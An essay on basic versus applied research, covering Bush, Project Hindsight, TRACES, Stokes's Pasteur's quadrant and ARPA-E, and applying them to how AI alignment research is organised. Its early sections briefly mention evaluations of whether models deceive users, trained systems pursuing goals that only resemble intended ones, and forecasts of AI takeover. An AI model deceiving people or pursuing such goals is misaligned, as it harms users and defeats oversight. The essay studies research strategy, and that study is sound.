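# Use-inspired basic research and Pasteur's quadrant as a model for AI alignment research

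## Why alignment researchers argue about basic and applied work

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than any that exist today. The problem arises because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. They take a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and change those numbers little by little until the outputs score well. The resulting system works, but its developers have no full account of how it works or what it will do in situations unlike its training. Much alignment research happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The rest happens in universities, non-profit institutes and a few government bodies.

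Basic research usually means research that aims to understand a phenomenon, while applied research aims to solve a practical problem. A physicist who asks why some metals lose all electrical resistance in extreme cold is doing basic research, and an engineer who needs a cable that wastes less power is doing applied research. One project can have both aims. When people look for a fundamental explanation because they cannot solve their practical problem without it, they are doing use-inspired basic research.

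Most fields mix basic and applied research and rarely argue about it. Alignment researchers do argue about it, because they disagree about what the problem is and may not have long to solve it.

### What the researchers do

Agent foundations, at the theoretical end, is the mathematical study of reasoning and goal-directed action by an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world, and has to reason about itself. Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Alignment researchers use it to study how training shapes what a network computes. Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it, for instance by finding which patterns of internal activity correspond to which concepts.

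Other agendas start closer to what a developer needs. Scalable oversight looks for ways to help people judge AI work that they could not check unaided. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the original model to give answers with high predicted ratings. Evaluations test what a model can do and what it tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives its users.

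### No agreed statement of the problem

Alignment researchers don't agree on what success would be, whereas vaccine developers know roughly what they are aiming for, even when they have no idea how to get there. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that was working on alignment before any of today's frontier labs existed, made this lack of agreement the centre of its research. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its then director, Nate Soares (2018), described MIRI's work as "deconfusion", meaning getting to the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

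His example is infinity. At ten he could ask how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, or what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides, but neither he nor the best mathematicians of 1700 had anything coherent to say about it. At twenty he could think about it clearly, even though he was less able than those mathematicians, because later ones had worked out better concepts and he only had to learn them.

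Soares thought everybody was still in the position of the ten-year-old on alignment. The game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo reason only about a board, which is one reason nobody worries that they will take over the world. Some of the difficulties of alignment seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world. That can't require an exact physical model, because ancient humans reasoned well without physics. Perhaps it requires a small representation of reality as a whole, but Soares could not explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits would count as one when a program's model of a chessboard does not. He took this as a sign that he could not yet state that part of the alignment problem, let alone solve it.

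Soares also thought the confusion was dangerous, because developers could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work, without clear concepts. Evolution produced human intelligence without any concepts, by selecting for reproduction, but humans want other things, such as ice cream, and use birth control. Training by trial and error might similarly produce a capable system whose goals only resemble the ones its developers trained for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, illustrated the problem with an imaginary world whose people try to land on the Moon before they have calculus or Newton's mechanics. On this view, applied work on the AI of the day would contribute little to aligning AGI. Soares expected that even if current systems became much more robust, an AGI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to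 align.

Soares acknowledged that, for the time being, people had to judge whether deconfusion was succeeding mostly by abstract arguments, with weak support from demonstrations, and that most outsiders would see no practical interest in it. MIRI had also decided to keep its new results private by default, so outsiders could not check them. His historical precedents support his case less than they seem to. Michael Faraday had sound intuitions about electromagnetism decades before James Clerk Maxwell put them into equations, but he got them by studying the phenomenon in a laboratory, while MIRI was trying to understand systems that nobody had built. With *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), the institute turned towards policy and public outreach, and it now keeps only a very small alignment research team.

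The same disagreement came back in 2026, this time over how many people work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment*, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026) listed everyone they knew of who was trying to do this directly. Their short list consisted of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group built around a research bet by Paul Christiano; probably a newly announced organisation called Sequent; parts of Google DeepMind that work on agent foundations and debate; and some scattered individuals. They said everybody else contributes less directly, through evaluations, risk assessments, policy or the study of how models go wrong, or by making current models behave well. They did not call this a mistake, and neither of them works on alignment. The post was first titled *PSA: Almost nobody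 is working on alignment*, which they later conceded was needlessly provocative.

Christiano replied that he would put the number at a few hundred. The gap is large almost entirely because the two sides count different work. Christiano counts research on existing models if he expects the techniques to stay important as models improve, and he named supervision methods, interpretability, the science of how training generalises, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. He agreed that the field has put much more into incremental improvement than into methods that would work at any level of capability, partly in the hope of aligning slightly superhuman systems and then "building the plane as we fly it". He also saw a real chance that incremental methods will break down if AI progress suddenly accelerates. But he rejected the conclusion that incremental work doesn't help.

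The main disagreement is over whether results from present models carry over to far more capable ones. Another commenter gave the usual reasons for doubt: what works on current systems may tell you little about what works on a superintelligence, and researchers trying to align current systems will gravitate to methods that depend on the model being weak, because those succeed most easily. Having a person read every answer, for example, works only as long as the person can spot the mistakes. Others in the thread thought that Nguyen and Barnett had applied this standard unevenly, counting ARC's speculative version of interpretability but leaving out the people who build on existing interpretability methods. Nguyen and Barnett had also counted debate, which one commenter said clearly does not scale indefinitely.

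In one reply, a commenter asked what "aligning superintelligence" meant. It could mean finding techniques that work for AI of any capability, or only techniques good enough for the earliest superintelligent systems, which might then have time to work out how to align their successors. The commenter thought the second goal might be much easier and plausibly sufficient. Which goal researchers choose matters a great deal for whether they should do basic or applied work. A guarantee at every level of capability would be hard to get without deep theory, but improving today's methods might be enough to make the next few generations of models trustworthy.

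One commenter made a broader argument against theory. Five years earlier, the commenter said, people had assumed that building AGI would require fundamental insights into intelligence, and had hoped that the same insights would show how to steer it. Developers had since got most of the way with data, computing power and trial and error, so alignment would have to advance by trial and error too. Another commenter asked how trial and error could work on a general intelligence that is out of control. Experiments on a superintelligence require that somebody has built one, and the first serious error may leave no chance to try again. The thread then turned to the history of science, where even MIRI's own example of rockets supported both sides. Theorists had worked out trajectories long before anyone reached orbit, but armies had been firing rockets for centuries before there was any theory. Nobody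 produced direct evidence on whether trial and error would work on a superintelligence, and it is hard to see how they could have. The nearest available test is whether a technique developed on one generation of models still works on the next, but passing it would leave the sceptics' worry about a sudden break mostly unanswered.

### No agreement on the time left

If researchers had fifty years, they could pursue all of these approaches and see which ones worked. Some forecasters think researchers have at least a couple of decades, and others think they have about a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2050 as the median year if that happens. In *Q3.5 Timelines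 Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. They expect an AI that outdoes the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

Definitions do not explain much of this gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone is at least as demanding on capability, since it requires AI to be better than top experts at virtually everything. But wording can still shift forecasts by decades. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on a survey by the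 research group AI Impacts, 1,580 AI researchers in late 2024 gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

The short forecasts also change quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave median dates of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) for an AI that could replace a lab's software engineers, an easier milestone than replacing its researchers. The biggest single cause of the November revision was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

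The record of forecasters who expect slower progress is a reason not to rely on them either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the past 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also answered months before METR's report. Eighteen months is a short record for judging a forecast about 2050, but it makes it hard to treat long timelines as the cautious estimates.

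Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half. He advises against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and against plans that fail if the crucial events come later. This advice seems right whichever forecast one prefers. It counts equally against devoting all alignment research to a theory that may take thirty years and against devoting all of it to the faults of this year's models.

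Alignment researchers can favour either basic or applied work and still be in a hurry. Soares wrote in 2018 that "haste is essential", and his response was to do basic research faster by hiring engineers to build software on which MIRI could test its ideas. Christiano defends incremental work on present models, yet Mowshowitz reports that by November 2026 Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months and was calling for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Both want understanding soon. The open question is which way of choosing, funding and using research suits a field that is both confused and short of time.

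## The linear model: basic science first, applications later

The best-known approach to research is to let scientists follow their curiosity and trust that uses will turn up later. This approach rests on the linear model, in which ideas move one way, from basic research through applied research and development to products. In alignment, it would favour theorists. Funders would pay them to understand intelligence and agency, without directing their work, and expect engineers to turn the results into safe systems later.

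Most accounts of the linear model start with Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the American Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked him how the country could use in peacetime what it had learned from organising science for war. *Science—the Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945) recommended that the government set up a new agency to fund basic research, mainly in universities. Five years later Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF), which differed somewhat from the agency Bush had proposed. People still cite the report in arguments over research funding, often to support stronger claims than Bush made.

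### What Bush claimed

Bush wrote, "Basic research is performed without thought of practical ends." He said it produces general knowledge of nature, which helps with many practical problems but may not completely solve any of them, and that applied research then supplies the complete solutions. The political scientist Donald Stokes wrote in *Completing the Bush Model* that the quoted sentence should not be read as a definition, though readers have often taken it for one. If it were a definition, nobody could do basic research because of a practical problem, and use-inspired basic research would be a contradiction in terms. Research that yields general knowledge can still have a practical motive if basic research is defined by the knowledge it produces, and Stokes built his alternative to the linear model on that possibility.

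Bush ignored usefulness because he thought nobody could predict which basic research projects would prove useful, though some certainly would. He thought it very likely that progress on heart disease and cancer would come from discoveries in unrelated subjects, perhaps surprising the people who made them. So he wanted scientists to work "on subjects of their own choice". The new agency would choose which institutions to fund and would answer to the President and Congress, while the universities kept control of staff, methods and the scope of the research.

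This is a good argument for spreading money widely but a weaker one for ignoring use altogether, because an area can be likely to produce useful results even when each project in it is uncertain. In his own medical programme, for example, Bush wanted broad support for chemistry, physiology, bacteriology, parasitology and the other sciences underlying medicine, so the practical goal had already narrowed the field before any scientist chose a subject.

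Bush also claimed that technology depends on basic research, which he called "scientific capital" and "the pacemaker of technological progress". In the nineteenth century Americans had made much progress by applying mechanical ingenuity to European discoveries, but by 1945 Europe was in ruins and the newer industries depended more directly on science. Bush's best evidence came from the war. The US Army's death rate from disease had fallen from 14.1 per thousand in the First World War to 0.6 in the Second, and he credited this to knowledge that basic researchers had built up beforehand. Government coordination then got penicillin from the laboratory to the troops in a fraction of the usual time. Bush expected firms to exploit discoveries for profit without prompting, but not to pay for basic research on the scale the country needed. On this account the public pays for the discoveries, and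 the doctors, generals and manufacturers who later use them have no part in choosing the research questions.

Bush's last claim was that basic research loses out when it shares a budget with applied work. "Research will always suffer when put in competition with operations," he argued, because an operating agency constantly has to show tangible results. The more famous version comes from an appendix by a committee under the geographer Isaiah Bowman, which described a "perverse law" that, under pressure for immediate results, applied research "invariably drives out pure" unless somebody deliberately protects the pure research. If that is right, the people responsible for products should not choose the basic research questions or control their funding. Bush therefore asked for an independent agency that could commit funds for five years or longer.

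The evidence for the perverse law was thin. Bush estimated that between 1930 and 1940 research spending rose from $116 million to $240 million in industry and from $24 million to $69 million in government, but only from $20 million to $31 million in universities. He concluded that industry and government had gone from spending six times as much as the universities and research institutes to spending nearly ten times as much, though his own figures give 5.6 and 8.7. These figures show that applied research grew faster, but not that it drove anything out, since university research grew by half over the same decade. Only the endowed institutes shrank, and falling endowment income might explain that by itself. The Bowman committee made a more relevant estimate, that before the war pure research got about 5% of industry's research money, 15% of the government's and 70% of the universities'. Basic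 research was therefore scarce in organisations that had operations to run, but the percentages don't show whether applied work had displaced it or those organisations had never wanted much of it.

For alignment, this may be the most important of Bush's claims, because a frontier lab that both sells and studies models is the kind of operating organisation he had in mind.

Bush separated basic from applied research less rigidly than his reputation suggests. He described much of the government's own research as falling between the two, because it had practical objectives but involved long investigations "of a fundamental nature". The Bowman committee likewise remarked that industrial scientists sometimes approach specific problems from a broad fundamental viewpoint. The general argument was not new either. Kaldewey and Schauz, who traced the history of the term "basic research", note that British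 scientists were defending pure science by its later usefulness as early as the 1830s. The term took shape in the 1930s and 1940s and became dominant after 1945.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

Bush had argued mostly from examples. In the 1960s two American agencies tried counting instead, and got opposite results.

The Department of Defense went first, with Project Hindsight. Its leaders, Chalmers Sherwin and Colonel Raymond Isenson, wanted to know which research had improved the country's weapons. They compared recent designs of 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment with the equipment that had done the same job 10 to 20 years earlier. Where the new design was better or cheaper, they looked for the pieces of research and early development responsible. They called each piece an event, roughly a short stretch of work in which somebody had a new idea and showed it was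 feasible.

Sherwin and Isenson found 710 events. The improvements came from many small advances working together, and only about a tenth of these advances had existed when engineers designed the older equipment. They classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Undirected science, the kind that Bush wanted universities to do, accounted for 0.3%, or two events. Nearly 95% of the events began with a recognised defence need.

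The Department of Defense's report on the project concluded that research is most productive in an environment organised around problems, such as weapons development. It also noted that 95% of the knowledge the department used had come from work the department had supported, and that the department would keep asking for money to support more. The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because anybody who starts from weapons and looks for recent improvements to them will mostly find work that the military paid for.

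Scientists attacked the study at once. Physics Today's *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* reported in 1967 that federal research officials also denied that the study had much direct bearing on the usefulness of basic research in general. But they liked its method and were considering applying it to basic science.

The NSF's reply was *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, which it commissioned from the IIT Research Institute in Chicago. The researchers picked five innovations: magnetic ferrites (a material used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a technique in which chemists trap reactive molecules in a frozen gas to study them). They charted the key research events behind each one, some going back to the 1850s, and sorted the events into non-mission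 research (which had no practical goal), mission-oriented research, and development. The chart for ferrites, for instance, starts with non-mission work in crystal chemistry. About 70% of all the events were non-mission research, and those events were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

That timing explains much of the disagreement, because Hindsight looked back only about 20 years, just short of the decade in which TRACES found non-mission research at its peak. Suppose a device depends on ten basic discoveries made 25 years before it and ten engineering advances made in the ten years before it. Even if both count correctly, a team that looks back 20 years will give basic science no credit, and a team that looks back 50 years will give it half.

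It is tempting to conclude that TRACES was simply the better study, but a longer window isn't automatically a fairer one. If you go back far enough, every electrical device depends on Michael Faraday, and that tells a funder almost nothing about what to support this year. The right window depends on the decision. An official who wants better radar within ten years has good reason to care about the work that improved radar over the last ten or twenty, while a government planning for its grandchildren should care about the longer record. Alignment researchers who disagree about how much time is left will therefore also disagree about which of these studies is relevant to them. (How long research really takes to reach use is a separate matter, with better data than either study had.)

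The two studies also classified work differently. Hindsight classed the development of a new material, or the first demonstration of a new concept, as technology, but the same work could be classed as non-mission research under the TRACES definitions. Hindsight dealt with military equipment, whereas TRACES dealt with five mostly civilian innovations, a tiny sample. Counting events also treats them all as equally important. The creation of the transistor, one of the few events that Hindsight credited to basic science, counted no more than a minor improvement to a component.

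Each agency had so much freedom in choosing the time window, the categories and the cases that a favourable result is not very surprising. The Department of Defense found that defence research was effective, and the NSF, which exists largely to fund non-mission research, found the same for non-mission research. I don't read this as bad faith on anyone's part, but neither percentage deserves much trust as a measure of what basic science contributes.

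### Patents that cite papers

Both studies relied on experts to decide what counted as a key event in a small number of histories. Jones and Ahmadpoor (2017), in *The Dual Frontier*, used citations instead, which let them cover 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. A patent has to cite earlier work that bears on whether it is new, usually other patents but sometimes scientific papers. Papers cite the papers they build on. Jones and Ahmadpoor joined these citations into one network and looked for the shortest chain from each patent to any paper. A patent that cites a paper directly is one step from science. A patent that cites no papers but cites that patent is two steps away, and so on. They measured the distance from papers to later patents in the same way.

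They found that 61% of patents link back to at least one paper, and that 80% of cited papers link forward to at least one patent. The typical distance was two to four steps. According to Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Jones's business school, the 80% covers only papers with at least one citation, so the share of all papers must be lower.

Jones and Ahmadpoor thought that the indirect links, and the kinds of institution at either end of them, fit the core of the linear model. Their results on impact fit it less well. Papers and patents linked directly to the other domain had far more impact within their own domains than those further away, so a paper that inventors use directly also tends to matter more to other scientists. This may be partly because good papers attract citations from everybody, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that science suffers when it gets close to use.

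A citation link is weak evidence of where any particular invention came from, because patent citations exist to mark out what the inventor can legally claim. An inventor may cite a paper that played no part in the work, or learn a great deal from one and never cite it. A chain of four citations is weaker still, because nothing guarantees that the same knowledge passed along the whole chain. Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation. *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects to how heavily researchers rely on them, and reports that 11 of the 15 most relevant articles in *Management Science* since 2010 did so.

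The network also contains no information about motives, so a paper by someone trying to cure a disease counts the same as a paper by someone who was merely curious. The 80% therefore doesn't measure how useful undirected science is. And because the search runs from patents back to earlier papers, it misses cases that contradict the linear model, where the invention came first and the science followed. Steam engines, for example, were in use for more than a century before physicists developed thermodynamics, largely by trying to understand the engines.

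### Did anyone believe the linear model?

In *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), the engineer Stephen Kline and the economist Nathan Rosenberg objected that the linear model has no feedback and starts with research, which is usually not where innovation begins. In their chain-linked model, innovation typically begins when somebody sees a possible market and sketches a design. Engineers then work out the design in detail, test it, redesign it, produce it and sell it. At every step they find faults that send them back to an earlier one, and complaints from users can send them back to the beginning.

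Research runs alongside this chain, and people can turn to it from any point, even as late as production. When engineers hit a problem, they first try what they already know or can look up, and commission new research only if that fails. Kline and Rosenberg still included a direct path from new science to new products. They thought innovators seldom take it, but that it can create whole industries, as it did with semiconductors and lasers. They also included a path back to science, since new products give scientists better instruments.

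In Bush's model the curious scientist chooses the research questions, whereas in the chain-linked model it is often an engineer who is stuck. An AI developer might notice that a model flatters its users, try the known remedies, and only after they fail ask why training on human ratings produces flattery. That is a basic research question, but nobody would have asked it in quite that form without the failed product.

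The historian David Edgerton went further in *"The Linear Model" Did Not Exist* (2004), arguing that hardly anyone had ever held the model and that critics had largely made it up to have something to refute. On his reading, Bush was asking for money for one small part of American research and had no general theory of innovation. The sums in Bush's report support this. The programme for universities and institutes would cost about $50 million a year once fully running, while industry alone had spent $240 million on research in 1940.

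Benoît Godin, in *The Linear Model of Innovation* (2006), agreed that Bush's report contains only a rudiment of the model, but thought the model was real. In his account, different groups built it over several decades. Scientists linked basic research to applied research, people who managed and measured industrial research added development, and economists later added production and the spread of new products. The model then lasted because governments kept using basic research, applied research and development as the categories for research spending in their official statistics. Godin's argument is more convincing than Edgerton's. Edgerton may be right that few people would have defended the model if asked, but officials who divide a budget into those categories can still end up acting on it.

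Margherita Balconi, Stefano Brusoni and Luigi Orsenigo defended the model outright in their 2010 paper *In Defence of the Linear Model*. They complained that critics had attacked a caricature in which every innovation passes through every stage in order. They thought it worth keeping the claims that science is an important source of new technology and that scientific institutions do a distinct job under their own rules. This position is sensible, but it gives up most of what made the model linear.

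Despite their faults, TRACES and the patent network make it very hard to believe that technology could do without science in the long run, and Hindsight's window was too short for its two events out of 710 to show otherwise. But nothing in the evidence shows that the science has to come first, or that it has to come from people who ignore its uses. An alignment theorist therefore can't appeal to history to show that a full theory must precede any useful safety work. Bush's case for keeping the users of research away from the choice of questions then depends largely on the claim that applied work crowds out basic work. How much it does so may depend on who controls the budget and how long they are prepared to wait.

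## Stokes's quadrants and where alignment research falls in them

Bush's fear that applied work drives out basic work makes most sense if every project sits somewhere on a line between the two, so that each step towards use is a step away from understanding. Stokes, in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), replaced the line with two yes-or-no questions about a piece of research. Does it seek fundamental understanding? Do considerations of use guide it? The answers give four cells:

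| | Use does not guide the work | Use guides the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Bohr's quadrant: pure basic research | Pasteur's quadrant: use-inspired basic research |
| **Does not seek it** | (no name) | Edison's quadrant: pure applied research |

Niels Bohr wanted a model of the atom and had no product in mind. Thomas Edison and his laboratory developed products such as the light bulb through trial and error and paid little attention to theory. Louis Pasteur, who gave medicine the germ theory of disease and the first engineered vaccines, wanted both theory and practical uses. A single line from basic to applied research has no good place for him, because the midpoint would make him half a scientist and half an engineer.

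Stokes left one quadrant unnamed, and placed in it research that systematically explores a particular phenomenon without aiming at either a general explanation or an application. His example was the research on the markings and incidence of species behind Peterson's field guide to North American birds. He wrote that bird watchers might want to name the quadrant after Peterson, but he thought the example too limited to deserve it.

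Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, would also put much research on teaching there, such as assessments of how well teaching strategies work, partly because it has no immediate practical implications. This seems to define the quadrant too broadly. Someone who measures whether a teaching strategy works presumably wants teachers to use the better one, and Stokes classified research by what guides it, not by how soon it can be applied. The same confusion arises when people classify alignment theory.

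### Pasteur and the beet distillers

Pasteur began as a chemist studying crystals. In 1848 he discovered that some molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, which rotate polarised light in opposite directions. He came to believe that only living things produce this kind of asymmetry. In 1854 he moved to the University of Lille, in a region where manufacturers fermented beet sugar into alcohol. There he found that one of the by-products of fermented beet juice also rotated polarised light. He thought its structure was too different from sugar's for the asymmetry to have come from the sugar, so he suspected that something alive had made it.

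Then a local manufacturer called Bigo found that his beets had stopped producing alcohol and, as McGill University tells the story, begged Pasteur to look into it. No chemist could have told Bigo much, because nobody understood how sugar ferments. According to *The Life of Pasteur*, most chemists followed Justus von Liebig, who thought a ferment was an unstable organic substance that made the sugar break up. But years earlier, Charles Cagniard-Latour had seen that yeast consists of cells that reproduce by budding, and had suggested that their growth might transform the sugar.

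A question about Bigo's beets led Pasteur to ask whether fermentation is a chemical breakdown or the activity of something alive. In August 1857 he sent a paper on lactic acid fermentation to the scientific society in Lille. In December he told the Academy of Sciences that living processes accompany the splitting of sugar into alcohol and carbonic acid. Different microorganisms make different products. Yeast makes alcohol, while certain bacteria make lactic acid and sour the batch. A producer who knows this can look for the wrong organisms in a failing vat and try to kill them or keep them out.

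Industry gained a lot from Pasteur's work. Education Week (2003) lists pasteurisation and better large-scale brewing among the results of germ theory, along with vaccines and antiseptic routines in hospitals. According to The New York Sun's *Toasting Louis Pasteur*, pasteurisation was originally a treatment for wine, but winemakers have since replaced it with other methods such as filtration. These also control microbes, so Pasteur's explanation still applies. Science gained too, because the same work led him to discover that some organisms live without oxygen. His exchange with industry went on for decades, and in 1879 he publicly thanked several brewers and producers who had opened their works to him.

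Historians disagree about what drove Pasteur. In *Louis Pasteur, Free Lance of Science*, Dubos (1950) thought he had sacrificed higher ambitions, because as a young man he had planned to study the structure of matter and the origin of life but then spent more and more of his time on practical matters. Hervé This (2023) accepts that industrial Lille helped to redirect him but thinks he was still following his idea about asymmetry and life. Stokes's summary, quoted in Education Week, was that "the mature Pasteur never did a study that wasn't applied". Coffey (2017), drawing on Stokes, adds that Pasteur's research became more fundamental as his problems became more applied.

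The disagreement does little to weaken Stokes's classification, because his questions require only that both motives were present, and both Dubos and This leave room for that. But yes-or-no answers don't show how much each motive contributed. Pasteur was already interested in fermentation for theoretical reasons when he took up Bigo's problem, and he might have reached the same theory without it, perhaps later.

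### Two tracks

The grid does not show change over time. Stokes added time in a diagram later in the book, which people rarely cite but Klahr considers much more important. In this diagram, understanding and technology advance on separate tracks. Pure basic research improves existing understanding, while pure applied research and development improve existing technology. Either track can advance for a long time without much help from the other. Use-inspired basic research lies between the tracks, takes problems and knowledge from both, and adds to both.

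Influence can therefore run in either direction between basic research and technology, whereas the linear model includes only the influence of research on technology. Klahr's examples are solid-state physics, which eventually made the mobile phone possible, and Edison's power networks, whose problems eventually led to very abstract mathematics about complex networks. Stokes's publisher gives the example of semiconductors. After the invention of the transistor, engineers kept making devices smaller, and the small devices revealed quantum effects that physicists then wanted to explain.

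Klahr's main complaint is that readers have turned the grid into a ranking. Many redraw it with arrows along the two axes that seem to point toward Pasteur's quadrant, though Stokes drew no such arrows. One pair of management scholars even concluded that faculty who work only in Bohr's or only in Edison's quadrant probably don't belong in a professional school. Klahr is right that the two-track diagram needs all three kinds of research, but he slightly overstates Stokes's neutrality. Stokes wanted a new compact between science and government that recognised the importance of use-inspired basic research, so he evidently thought it got too little recognition.

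### What the grid classifies

Stokes's questions sort pieces of research by what inspires them, but because he named the quadrants after people, it is easy to start sorting people, laboratories or whole fields instead. For example, *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), an economist's account of designing institutions such as school admissions, places its entire approach firmly in Pasteur's quadrant. A field is usually too big to fit in one quadrant, and Klahr finds all four kinds of work in the learning sciences. Even Pasteur's own early work on crystals looks more like research in Bohr's quadrant than in Pasteur's.

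The Roots of Progress' *Pasteur's quadrant* objects that even a single project can be too big to place in one quadrant. It holds that a project has one goal at a time, either to discover something or to invent something, and that Pasteur stood out for how quickly he could switch between them. His fermentation work began as an attempt to improve a process and turned into science. His vaccine work moved from science to invention when a botched experiment on animal disease gave him the clue to a vaccine. The inventors of the transistor wanted a device but had to stop several times to work out some physics.

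Stokes would probably have denied that researchers have to choose one goal at a time. He argued that science doesn't actually work as a conflict between understanding and use, or divide into basic and applied research accordingly. By looking at a failing vat through a microscope, Pasteur could learn something about both fermentation and Bigo's beets. Whether Stokes or the objection is right, researchers who have to switch goals often need the skills for both kinds of work and managers who will let them change course.

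Venkatesh Narayanamurti, a Harvard professor of technology policy who once worked at Bell Labs, wanted to abandon the categories. He and his co-authors made the case in *RIP*, in Issues in Science and Technology. They objected that Stokes classified research by the researcher's motive at the time of the work, although its importance may take decades to appear. They also thought that Stokes's two-track diagram still separated science from technology everywhere except in use-inspired basic research, and that keeping the words "basic" and "applied" preserved the prejudice against applied work. Narayanamurti and Tsao later developed the argument into a general account of research in *The Genesis of Technoscientific Revolutions*. Shaastra's *Pairing up* (2022) summarises their view as being that science and technology are inseparable and produce revolutions by acting together.

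*RIP* replaces the categories of basic and applied research with discovery, which creates new knowledge about the world, and invention, which creates knowledge that results in a new tool, device or process. Narayanamurti and his co-authors traced both through half a century of Nobel Prizes in physics. Inventions repeatedly made discoveries possible, and the discoveries often turned out to be useful. The Bell Labs team had to invent a working transistor to demonstrate the transistor effect. In a later type of transistor, whose conducting layer was so thin that it was practically two-dimensional, Klaus von Klitzing discovered that voltage can rise in uniform steps. Zhores Alferov and Herbert Kroemer invented layered semiconductors that made better lasers, and physicists who built on this work found what behaved like particles with a third of an electron's charge.

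Stokes has decent replies to part of this. He wrote that technology often inspires science, and Klahr reads his diagram as allowing purely applied research to contribute to fundamental knowledge. He also needed the word "basic" because his alternative to the linear model depended on showing that Pasteur's work was as basic as Bohr's.

Stokes has less to say about hindsight, but so do his critics. Discovery and invention describe what research produced, but a funder has to decide before there are any results. A chain of Nobel Prizes also leaves out research that led nowhere. Funders can at least consider aims at the start, even if they predict little. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026) argues that Stokes's grid and its rivals explain how science and technology interact but give little help in identifying which individual papers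 have technological potential.

Outcomes are also a poor guide to motives. Nylon came out of research into polymer chemistry by accident, and von Klitzing's discovery turned out to have important applications. A project that produces both a paper and a patent has served understanding and use, but its members may have been aiming at only one of them.

### Papers and patents at the Department of Energy

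That problem limits the best quantitative test of these ideas. *Simultaneous pursuit of discovery and invention in the US Department of Energy* (Goldstein and Narayanamurti, 2018) makes use of the department's organisational split between basic and applied research. The Office of Science funds basic research, and the technology offices, such as the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), fund applied work. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which Congress modelled on the military research agency DARPA, funds both. If the boundary hinders good research, ARPA-E should do better than the other offices.

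Goldstein and Narayanamurti collected data on nearly 4,000 awards the department made to outside recipients, mainly businesses and universities, in fiscal years 2010 to 2015. They then looked for the papers and patents from each award. Their main outcome was whether an award had produced at least one of each. ARPA-E awards were significantly more likely to do so than similar awards from the rest of the department. In the working paper, Goldstein and Narayanamurti (2017) put the odds at least five times higher.

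The Washington think tank ITIF (2018) reported this as "five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. The mistake hardly matters when the outcome is rare. If an award has a 1% chance of producing both, multiplying the odds by five raises the chance to about 4.8%, rather than 5%.

An earlier analysis that Goldstein did for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) counted papers and patents separately:

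| Office | Awards with a paper | Awards with a patent | Funding per patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E | 44% | 13% | $8.2 million |
| Office of Science | 27% | 2% | $18.1 million |
| EERE | 18% | 5% | $28.4 million |

The raw percentages overstate ARPA-E's performance because its awards were larger and slightly longer than those of the Office of Science. When Goldstein adjusted for size, length, type of recipient and starting year, ARPA-E projects published at the same rate as Office of Science projects. They still published more than EERE projects, and their odds of getting a patent were three times as high.

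The most interesting result is that, after the adjustments, ARPA-E produced as much science per award as the Office of Science. If the Bowman committee's perverse law held everywhere, ARPA-E should have produced less, because it sought useful technology while the Office of Science funds science for its own sake. ARPA-E papers also received as many citations and appeared as often in top journals, although Goldstein defined these as leading journals on energy and fuels, which may favour ARPA-E.

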